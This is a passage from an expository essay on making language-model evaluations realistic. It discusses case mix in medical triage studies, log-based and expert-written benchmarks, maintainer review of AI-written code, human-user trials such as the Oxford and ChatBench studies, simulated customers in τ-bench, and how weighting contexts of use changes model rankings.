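The models' odds of giving the right advice were about one and a half times as high on the patients' cases:

(0.676 / 0.324) / (0.578 / 0.422) ≈ 1.52

It would be easy to conclude that models find patients' descriptions easier, but their accuracy fell in two of the three categories. The average rose because two thirds of the patients' cases called for an ordinary appointment, which the models nearly always recommended correctly, compared with one third of the clinicians' cases. If the models had kept their old accuracy in each category and only the mix of cases had changed, the average would have been

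(2 × 66.7 + 30 × 88.0 + 13 × 18.7) / 45 ≈ 67.0%

which accounts for nearly all of the increase. A program that told everybody to see a doctor, without hurrying, would also have scored 67% on the patients' cases, but only 33% on the clinicians'.

The sampling was sound. If most people who consult a symptom checker need an ordinary appointment, a tool that always recommends one will usually be right, and an estimate of everyday accuracy should reflect that. But the estimate is little help in judging whether a model can tell a dangerous case from a harmless one, and two emergencies are far too few to test this.

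The symptom checkers' accuracy rose further, from 48.9% to 67.8%, an odds ratio of 2.00. The new mix explains only about three points of the rise. However, their results on the old cases came from an earlier study, so the apps may have improved since. Kopka and colleagues also counted an app as right if either of the two students who entered a case got the right advice. Laypeople's accuracy was about the same on both sets, though with the patients' cases they recognised more of the emergencies and fewer of the self-care cases.

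The rankings changed too. Among the symptom checkers, NHS 111 rose from eighth place to joint first, and Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh. Among the language models, GPT-4 stayed first, but Llama 2 rose from last to second. Some of this is probably chance, because the standard deviation of the five models' scores on the patients' cases was 2.5 points, and a single case changes a score by 2.2 points.

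The team tested these models in November 2023, so the percentages don't show how well current models perform. The effect of the mix is arithmetic, so it would appear with any model that handles one category much better than the others.

Forum posts are also an imperfect sample of what people ask chatbots. They come from Reddit users who are well enough to type and who expect a doctor to read the whole post. Kopka and colleagues left out posts that were too short to judge, such as a single sentence about foot pain, but people may start a conversation with a chatbot that way. A good model would then ask where the foot hurts. These cases can't test that, because nobody can go back to the patient for an answer.

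### Logs, professionals and generated questions

Researchers can take real user questions from logged chatbot conversations. Two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each contain about a million conversations. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat's conversations come from people who used ChatGPT through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to let researchers collect what they typed. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) notes that such people are probably more interested in technology than the general population. They may also have kept their most private questions to themselves.

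Benchmark makers usually filter the logs, which changes the mix of tasks. WildBench's makers selected its 1,024 tasks from over a million conversations because the tasks were challenging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that WildBench prompts averaged 499 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 92 in MT-Bench, a set of 80 written questions. Part of that gap may come from choosing hard tasks, so the WildBench average doesn't show that real requests are usually that long.

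Automatic scoring requires more filtering. *K-Bench* (2026) cites RealClawBench as an example, which rebuilds the computer environments of 281 tasks from sessions in which developers worked with AI agents. RealClawBench can include a task only if someone can write a program to check the result. K-Bench keeps scientists' requests to AI agents as they were made and has judges score the work, so it preserves the mix of requests, but the scores depend on the judges. Neither approach can recover information missing from the log, such as what the user did with the answer.

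A benchmark can also combine real material with invented questions about it. *RealCompanion* (2026), which compares benchmarks built on records of particular people, therefore classifies them both by where the record came from and by whether the test questions were written by a person, written by a model, or taken unchanged from the record.

Much professional work never appears in public logs, so some benchmark makers ask professionals to write the tasks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers took the nine largest sectors of the American economy and chose the five mainly computer-based occupations in each with the highest total earnings. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on work they had done, and each task would take a professional about seven hours on average.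 For a published subset of 220 tasks, others from the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, although Grok's output occasionally mentioned its own name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, equalled or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. The graders agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons.

GDPval's mix of tasks reflects what employers pay for, which may differ a good deal from what people use chatbots for. The benchmark leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, specialised software or talking to other people. Its prompts also contain all the context the model needs, whereas finding out what a client or manager wants is often a large part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the model did worse.

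*Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* describes an attempt to design a benchmark with 23 people who work in or teach journalism. They disagreed about whether one benchmark could serve the whole profession. For example, a summary for readers has to hold their attention, while a reporter using a summary for research cares more about bias and where each claim came from. Some news organisations were willing to share internal data for research, but none would let the researchers publish it. The researchers instead built a prototype "cookbook" of three worked examples, in which a model extracts information from the records behind published news stories. Newsrooms can substitute their own data and scoring to make the test suit their work, but outsiders then can't check the results or easily compare them with another newsroom's.

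Because experts' time is expensive, Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tried to get more use out of it in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*. They worked with school social workers who describe a classroom incident to a chatbot and ask for questions to discuss with the teacher. With the social workers' help, the team filled in a form stating who uses the chatbot, what for, and which details vary between requests. A language model then wrote 100 prompts from the form and, for comparison, another 100 from a two-sentence description of the field. It had three example prompts each time.

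Truong and colleagues scored separately whether the social workers would bring such a situation to a chatbot (content realism) and whether they would word the request that way (style realism). An incident can be realistic even if a social worker wouldn't ask a chatbot for help with it. One social worker had seen all of the situations in a classroom that year, but another wouldn't consult a chatbot about a single incident, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack bag, and would first look for a pattern.

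Five of the six social workers preferred the prompts written from the form, and as a group they found the style of those prompts more realistic. An automatic measure of style did not reflect this preference, but it compared the wording with examples that several social workers had carefully revised together, and a social worker probably doesn't type requests that way at work. The prompts written from the form covered only 23% of the possible combinations of people, observations and interpretations, compared with 16% for the other set. The study involved one organisation and compared sets of prompts, so it is not evidence that a model that scores well on them would help social workers more.

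Developers who rely entirely on generated questions may choose the wrong system. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) tested systems that search a collection of documents before answering. The setup that scored highest on generated questions had the largest performance gap on people's own queries. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) had models reply to the help-seeker's side of 30 recorded emotional-support conversations. The three models also tested on its generated scenarios all scored lower on the recorded conversations, with GPT-5.4 Pro falling from 8.8 to 7.3. The help-seekers had been answering a human supporter, so their replies did not always fit what the model had said. Realistic items lowered scores here but raised them in the medical study. The fourth prediction allows both results, but the mix of cases explains most of the language models' rise in the medical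 study.

### Scoring work as its recipient would

A benchmark can have realistic tasks and still score the answers unrealistically. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% scored at least some answers by whether they exactly matched the key. Programming benchmarks commonly run automated tests instead, as SWE-bench Verified does for 500 real problems from open-source projects. In practice, a project's maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge, and they care about more than whether the tests pass.

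For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know which were which, and accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a share of 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were merely badly written.

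METR scored the same changes in two ways, so the difference must come from the scoring. The models may still be capable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while a human programmer would usually get comments and try again, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human changes, which suggests that realistic judgments can be inconsistent.

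In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers write down their standards in advance, because asking them to review every change by every new model would be slow. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and listed what they would check, marking some criteria as "blockers" that would stop them merging a change. A change that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other change is scored on the weighted share of criteria it meets. One check runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where a useful test should fail.

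One task is to add a function through which a program prints all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each multi-line warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the lines of a single warning would end up in different places. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that must be fixed before the change could be accepted.

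Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers than the previous version. It also adds criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the prompt mentions only one place. Its short prompts leave models to work out part of what the maintainer wants, whereas GDPval gives them all the context they need. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Both the tasks and the criteria changed, so these drops can't be attributed to stricter scoring alone.

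In FrontierCode, programs and a language model apply the maintainers' criteria to the models' code. No maintainer reads the code, so the score is a prediction of what maintainers would accept. The standard may also be higher than the one projects use day to day. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found faults in the originals.

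### When invented items are better

Random samples of real use contain few rare events. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 includes a request for help with a serious crime. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains no such request is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Safety researchers therefore write dangerous requests themselves. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two sets of such requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 ordinary queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On one measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to each other and about 0.06 for similarity to the ordinary queries. The second figure is to be expected, because dangerous requests should differ from ordinary ones. The similarity among the benchmark prompts is more worrying, because real attackers may use other languages, codes or role play.

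Some rare items can come from real cases. Kopka and colleagues suggest that researchers interested in unusual symptoms should sample patients who had them. A test could then include 15 real emergencies, enough for at least a rough estimate of how well a model recognises them. To estimate everyday accuracy, researchers could weight each category by its share of actual cases, which requires reliable figures for those shares.

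Invented cases are also better for finding out why a model gives a particular answer. Kopka and colleagues note that chest pain and shortness of breath probably mean a heart attack in an 85-year-old but a panic attack in a 20-year-old. A researcher can test whether a model takes age into account by changing only the age in an invented case.

Finally, whoever invents a test item knows the answer, as when a clinician decides what is wrong with a patient before writing the case. For the forum posts, by contrast, two doctors had to agree on the urgency from a short description of somebody they could not examine, and they may sometimes have been mistaken. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* recommends testing a system on both generated and real questions before release and treating a large gap between the two scores as a warning.

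## Testing models with real and simulated users

Unlike a forum post, a live user can answer a model's questions or misunderstand its reply. When researchers at Oxford and Microsoft recruited people to use language models in experiments, a model's score when working alone was a poor guide to how well people did with its help. Recruiting people takes time, so many developers have a second language model play the user instead. Several teams have compared these simulated users with real ones.

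### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, were asked to imagine being the patient. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. They had to name at least one relevant condition to be counted correct on that question.

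The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no model. People without a model could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and questions directly, 60 times per scenario.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
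|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right action about as often as people without one, but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a model, which puts that group's success rate at no more than about 48%.

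The large drop, from an average of 94.9% to under 34.5%, was in naming conditions. The models on their own chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so there was less room for a drop, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model and its users was not statistically significant. The action probably matters more to a patient, since someone with meningitis who goes to hospital suspecting something else will still see a doctor.

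### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. GPT-4o had mentioned at least one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. On average, then, the success rate fell in two steps:

94.9% (model alone) → 68.6% (mentioned in the conversation) → under 34.5% (in the person's answer)

About 26 points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 more because people did not pass on a relevant condition that it had mentioned.

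To study the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information that the model needed, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the scenario. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

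The second loss arose partly because the models offered several possibilities. They suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were right, so picking from them at random would have been right 34% of the time. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right, so they could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad. One participant said that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later, which was sensible but gave the model less information.

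Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on the matching scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The comparison is rough because each of the ten scenarios had only about 24 matching questions on average. A score of 80% on 24 questions has a standard error of about eight points, which is enough to weaken a correlation but not to produce a gap of 60 points.

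The trial sampled more than a thousand people but only ten situations, the kind of imbalance Brunswik complained about. It is good evidence about British adults facing these ten scenarios. The percentages might be quite different for other illnesses, and Bean and colleagues note that they chose common conditions whose symptoms people may already know.

### Exam questions as conversations

In the second experiment, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions by talking to a chatbot. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgment and came from MMLU, a benchmark that tests broad knowledge. In the main study, 650 people each answered three questions alone and nine with help. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and participants didn't know which. Some participants tried each question themselves before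 turning to the chatbot, and the rest went straight to it. They had to send it at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked. They earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

The researchers measured each model's AI-alone score in two ways. In the letter-only version, the model had to reply with A, B, C or D. In the free-text version, it could answer in any form, and GPT-4o then extracted the answer. The letter-only scores differed from the user-AI scores by 21 percentage points on average, and the free-text scores by 10. The answer format therefore accounted for about half of the apparent difference between a benchmark and a conversation, and a benchmark maker can change the format without recruiting anybody.

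Format still matters in newer models. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), models judged how urgently patients needed care. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 4 of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. That difference was unusually large; over 170 matched responses, its accuracy rose only from 64.1% with exam-style prompts to 68.2% with messages written like a patient's. The study partly repeats *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which used 60 written cases.

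When Chang's team tested the models alone with free text, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points. The gap shrank to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and to 5 among people who had tried the question themselves first, as the second prediction implies. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly, but a company using it to decide whether GPT-4o was worth its price would have greatly overestimated the model's advantage.

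### Why people narrow the gap

People get less out of a strong model than it could give them, partly because they leave information out of their prompts. In one test question, a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and the user must choose which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. Suppose the user types "which numbers round to 500?" The model correctly replies that whole numbers from 450 to 549 do. Because the prompt left out the options, the model can't identify 559 as the answer, and the user has to work that out.

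Chang and colleagues examined conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model always answered the same question correctly in free text on its own. They used GPT-4o to classify what had happened in each conversation.

| What the model had told the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

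The model had never given most of these people a correct answer, so they could not have ignored one. In 69% of the GPT-4o conversations and 58% of the Llama ones, the first real request was not a close copy of the benchmark question. Often it was a related but vaguer question that left out something essential.

The loss in the Oxford trial was larger after the model had responded. The tasks probably explain the difference. A ChatBench user who gets a clear answer only has to select the matching option, whereas the Oxford participants had to choose among several diagnoses and judge how alarming each one was. People make both kinds of request in real use, so neither experiment gives a general figure for the loss.

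Users also catch errors, which helps a weak model more because it makes more of them. Among people who had first tried a question themselves, using the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right ones wrong. Chang's team also examined questions that a model alone got right less than a tenth of the time but that a person got right with its help. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, apparently because of how the person phrased the question. In others, the person chose the right option even though the model didn't give it. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

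With GPT-4o, people scored lower than the model alone on 57% of the questions and higher on 15%. With Llama-3.1-8b, they scored lower on 39% and higher on 44%. Searchers similarly compensated for a poor search engine. Because the gap varies by model, a benchmark maker can't easily correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score. Even a formula combining the AI-alone score on each question with people's unaided score predicted how accurate people were with the AI only moderately well. The correlation was 0.55 or 0.63, depending on whether people had tried the question first.

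### Getting people to say more

A chatbot can ask users for details they leave out. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied 163 people who brought their own health questions to a chatbot. Participants rated a version that asked for missing details as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, and valued its questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. However, these ratings were opinions, and patients can't easily tell whether advice is correct.

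*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measured accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Participants described symptoms they actually had. One version let them lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, while the others interviewed them first. Among participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average at including that diagnosis in a list of five possibilities. It made no significant difference whether the model followed the questions taught in medical training or chose its own.

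Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to the incomplete or misleading information that people gave the models. The Oxford figures don't support such a simple explanation, because more of the drop occurred after the model had named a relevant condition. Interviewing patients addresses only the part that occurred before then. The Fitbit study scored the model's list of diagnoses but didn't establish whether participants understood it or acted on it sensibly. Its accuracy figures also come only from people who saw a clinician and reported the result.

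Models sometimes lack facts about the task rather than the user. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026), people caring for a wound asked very short questions, such as "Do I do it?" while washing their hands. The researchers gave such questions to seven models. On average, 68% of replies contained an error by the researchers' standards when the models saw only the conversation, 63% when they also had the procedure, and 55% when they had an aftercare handout as well.

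Others would rather train the users. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) draws on the Oxford results to discuss whether Britain's National Health Service should help people use commercial chatbots more safely. A leaflet could remind patients to mention their age and medicines. Teaching them which symptom matters is harder, which is why doctors ask questions.

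### Old models and assigned tasks

The models in both experiments are old. The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026. No one appears to have repeated either experiment with models from 2026, so the percentages don't measure how current chatbots perform. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer recommendations, which would reduce both losses. But if their AI-alone scores improve faster than their results with users, the gap could grow.

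As models improve, the measured scores are more likely to change than the reasons why communication between users and models fails. However capable a model is, it can only use the symptoms that a user mentions, either unprompted or in reply to a question, and the user still has to understand its answer.

Both experiments are also laboratory studies, even though people took part from home. The researchers assigned the tasks, and participants had nothing at stake beyond a small payment. Chang's team paid for correct answers to motivate participants, but acknowledged that people might behave differently with a question of their own. Participants in that study also answered 13 questions in a row, including an attention check.

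Role play could have made the Oxford task harder or easier than real life. A person with gallstones feels the pain and can answer follow-up questions about it, whereas a participant knows only what is in the case description. But the description already puts the symptoms into words and omits most irrelevant details. Real patients might also be more careful, as some bank customers were with their own accounts, or too frightened to think clearly. The Oxford team used invented cases to protect participants, and recommends more realistic tests once models succeed with the invented ones.

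### Simulated customers

Recruiting hundreds of people for every new model is impractical, so developers of interactive benchmarks often use simulated users. A widely used example is τ-bench, which tests AI agents (models that can take actions as well as write) as customer-service staff for an airline and an online shop. One language model simulates a customer with a goal, such as returning an item. The agent must talk to this customer, look up orders and change the database while following the company's rules. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent has given the customer any information the task requires.

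Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every run, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, because they acted as what the researchers call an "easy mode".

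The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while people waited for the agent to ask for them. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of its messages contained polite wording, compared with 15.3% of people's. People were also more willing to complain that a fee was ridiculous. Four models trained to imitate users had lower success rates than people did, but probably because they had trouble following the instructions; one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

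### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, Zhou's team created the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at a time, how the customer seeks or expresses clarity, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. For each feature of behaviour, the researchers compare its frequency among people with its frequency in the simulation:

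match = 100 × 2 × (smaller frequency) / (sum of the two frequencies)

Rates of 49% and 15.3% for politeness give a match of about 48, and rates of 1% and 29% for short messages give about 7. Each behaviour score is the average of several such matches.

The fifth score compares the agent's success with the simulator to its success with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and find the gap at each level. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, is the calibration error E, and the score is 100 × (1 − E). The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent agree with people's. The researchers also compare groups of people with one another in the same way, which shows how high a simulator could reasonably score.

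| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The overall gap of 16.7 points is weak evidence of how wrong the agent's success rate will be, because communication style accounts for about seven of those points and outcomes for less than one. GPT-4o had an index of 71.2, lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's, but its calibration error was smaller, at 0.096 against 0.119. A developer who only wants to estimate success rates might prefer GPT-4o. The matching formula also ignores how common a behaviour is. Frequencies of 1% and 2% produce the same score as 30% and 60%, although the second difference would change far more conversations. Zhou and colleagues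 advise reporting the components separately.

Better models did not reliably simulate people more accurately. Telling a simulator to act more like a person didn't work well either. The researchers wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they found and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

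The simulators' ratings were also unreliable. GPT-5.1, for example, rated the agent much more humanlike than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. People also often disagreed with the benchmark's scoring rule. Of the conversations that failed under this rule, they considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some people may have missed an error in the database, but other researchers have also found faults in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench.

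### Customers in four countries

A single simulated customer also cannot show how an agent's success varies between people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Among the Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at about 19 percentage points, although one of the two groups at that age had only 22 members. Differences between countries were not significant.

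The choice of simulator also affected the result. On all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Two companies using different simulators could therefore report success rates about nine percentage points apart for the same agent.

The average success rates hid larger differences between simulated and real users. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of success with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. Americans averaged 45.2%. But people succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks where the simulation always failed, and 39.0% of the time on those where it succeeded 60% of the time. The gap averaged 15.1 points across the six levels.

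Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They set the levels using five runs per task. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of failing all five runs. In a second round with the same simulator, the agent would therefore do better on average on the tasks it had always failed, and worse on those it had always completed. The test would have been fairer if the researchers had chosen the tasks with one set of runs and measured the simulator with another.

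Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. In the failures with people, they blamed the person for 62.2%. A developer relying on simulation would therefore spend too much time on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it cope with confused customers. The laboratory may exaggerate this confusion too, because a participant can misread an instruction to exchange the blue jacket for a larger one, while a real customer knows which jacket doesn't fit. The human figures are a better benchmark than the simulated ones, but they don't measure real customer service.

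### When a simulated user is good enough

The Oxford team also tried replacing its participants with simulated patients played by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and choosing the right action in 57.3%. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, so ten were not much more informative than one. Across the scenarios, their success in naming conditions was unrelated to people's, and their choice of action was only weakly related.

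One possible objection is that these simulators had not learned from how people use chatbots. To test whether such learning helps, Chang's team trained GPT-4o on the ChatBench conversations for 60% of the questions and had it play the user on the rest. The table gives the correlation, across questions, between each method's accuracy and that of real people using the chatbot.

| Method | With GPT-4o as chatbot | With Llama-3.1-8b as chatbot |
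|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Trained simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training clearly improved the simulator, mainly because it learned to make mistakes. The untrained simulator was worse than no simulated user, so adding one to a benchmark does not automatically make the results more realistic. Even after training, the simulator hardly improved on Llama's free-text score. It was also tested with the same two chatbots and the same kinds of question it had trained on. Developers want to know how people will do with a new chatbot, and nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to one.

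The practical case for simulated users is strong. They can run overnight, repeat a test exactly after every change to a model, and take part in conversations that would be distressing or dangerous for a person. Cost is a weaker argument for them. The 1,298 people in the Oxford trial were paid £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though the doctors' and researchers' time will have cost far more. The trial was also slow, with eight weeks of data collection and more than a year between then and publication.

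Simulated users are well suited to finding faults and checking whether a change has broken something that used to work. If an agent refunds the wrong order for a simulated customer, its developer has found a real fault. But success rates with simulated users should not be presented as success rates with people, because an agent that passes with a patient, articulate customer may still fail with an irritable one. A simulator also cannot show that a system serves different groups equally well unless somebody has checked the simulator against members of those groups.

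Comparing agents falls between these uses. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is sensible, but neither τ-bench study tested how well simulators rank agents, because each had people talk to only one agent. An agent that asks good questions could lose its advantage with simulated customers who volunteer everything. To test this, researchers would need to run several agents on the same tasks with simulated customers and with enough people to tell whether the same agent does best with both.

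## Why one realistic context is not enough for a general-purpose model

Suppose a benchmark used a simulated user that typed exactly what one real person would type. It would measure how well a model serves that person, but it would show little about how well the model serves her neighbour, who asks about other things and has told the chatbot different facts about himself. Even if they asked the same question, they might get different answers.

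### What a benchmark score averages over

In a field study, researchers fix a context of use and sample within it. To test the tour guide app, they choose a city, a kind of phone and a kind of visitor, then recruit different visitors and watch them use the same app.

A chatbot behaves differently from one user to the next. Along with the question, the model receives a context that may contain the company's instructions, earlier messages, stored facts about the user and the results of a web search. If two people ask "do we still have time for the museum?", one context may include the fact that the user uses a wheelchair, and the other that the user wants replies of under ten words. The model's word choice is also partly random, so the same person can ask twice and get two different answers. The company may replace the model with a new version at any time.

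Let m(q, c, v) be the average mark that version v earns on question q in model context c, over many repeated answers. Let w(q, c) be the share of all use that consists of question q in context c. The model's average performance in use is the sum, over every question and context, of

w(q, c) × m(q, c, v)

An offline evaluation with N items estimates something else:

score = [m(q₁, c₀, v) + … + m(q_N, c₀, v)] / N

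where c₀ is the empty context. Here every item has the same weight and every other context has a weight of zero. Replacing c₀ with one user's real history makes the test more realistic, but it still covers a single context. The weights w make up the distribution of use, and nobody has specified them for a general-purpose model, as ISO's definition of usability would require.

Questions and contexts are also correlated. Someone whose stored memories mention a heart condition probably asks more often than other people whether a workout is safe. A benchmark that attaches random profiles to random questions removes this correlation, which is the "artificial untying" of variables that Brunswik criticized. How good an answer is can also depend on the context, since advice to take up running suits some people better than others.

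### When the mix of uses decides the winner

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Model A scores 90 on coding questions and 60 on health questions, while model B scores 80 and 75. If coding makes up a share p of use and health the rest, the averages are

A: 90p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 30p

B: 80p + 75(1 − p) = 75 + 5p

and they are equal when p = 0.6.

| Coding's share of use | Model A | Model B |
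|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72 | 77 |
| 60% | 78 | 78 |
| 80% | 84 | 79 |

A software company should choose A and a clinic should choose B. A leaderboard with equal numbers of coding and health questions would put B ahead by 77.5 to 75, but only because of the decision to use equal numbers. Adding more questions would make all four category scores more precise but wouldn't help estimate p.

A ranking is safest when one model wins in every category, because that model then leads whatever the weights. If B scored 55 on health, for example, A would lead in both categories. The same arithmetic applies if the two categories are kinds of context, such as chats with and without stored memory.

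### Ten runs or ten users

Developers often repeat a benchmark several times and report the average. This reduces the chance variation between runs, but it does nothing about variation between users. Suppose that a model's score varies between users' contexts with a standard deviation of 5 points, and between runs in the same context with a standard deviation of 2. A team wants to estimate the average over all users, and picks its users at random. Its standard error is

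one user, ten runs: √(5² + 2²/10) ≈ 5.0

ten users, one run each: √((5² + 2²)/10) ≈ 1.7

Both designs take ten runs. Giving each of the ten users ten runs would take 100 runs and reduce the error only to about 1.6. Ordinary offline evaluation resembles the design with one user, except that its user has no history and was not chosen at random.

Researchers in educational testing have long used this reasoning, which they call generalizability theory, to decide how many examiners and tasks an exam needs. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to language models that grade learners' written requests. The study simulates three models, four wordings of the grading instructions and five runs of each combination. Its figures follow from variances that Kishore chose, so they illustrate the method and don't describe any real model. When one model graded the same requests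 repeatedly with the same instructions, its marks agreed at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single mark fell to 0.74 when the choice of model and wording counted as sources of error. Averaging five runs raised this to 0.78, while averaging four runs spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses the same theory to work out whether an audit of the brands that chatbots recommend needs more repetitions, more models or both.

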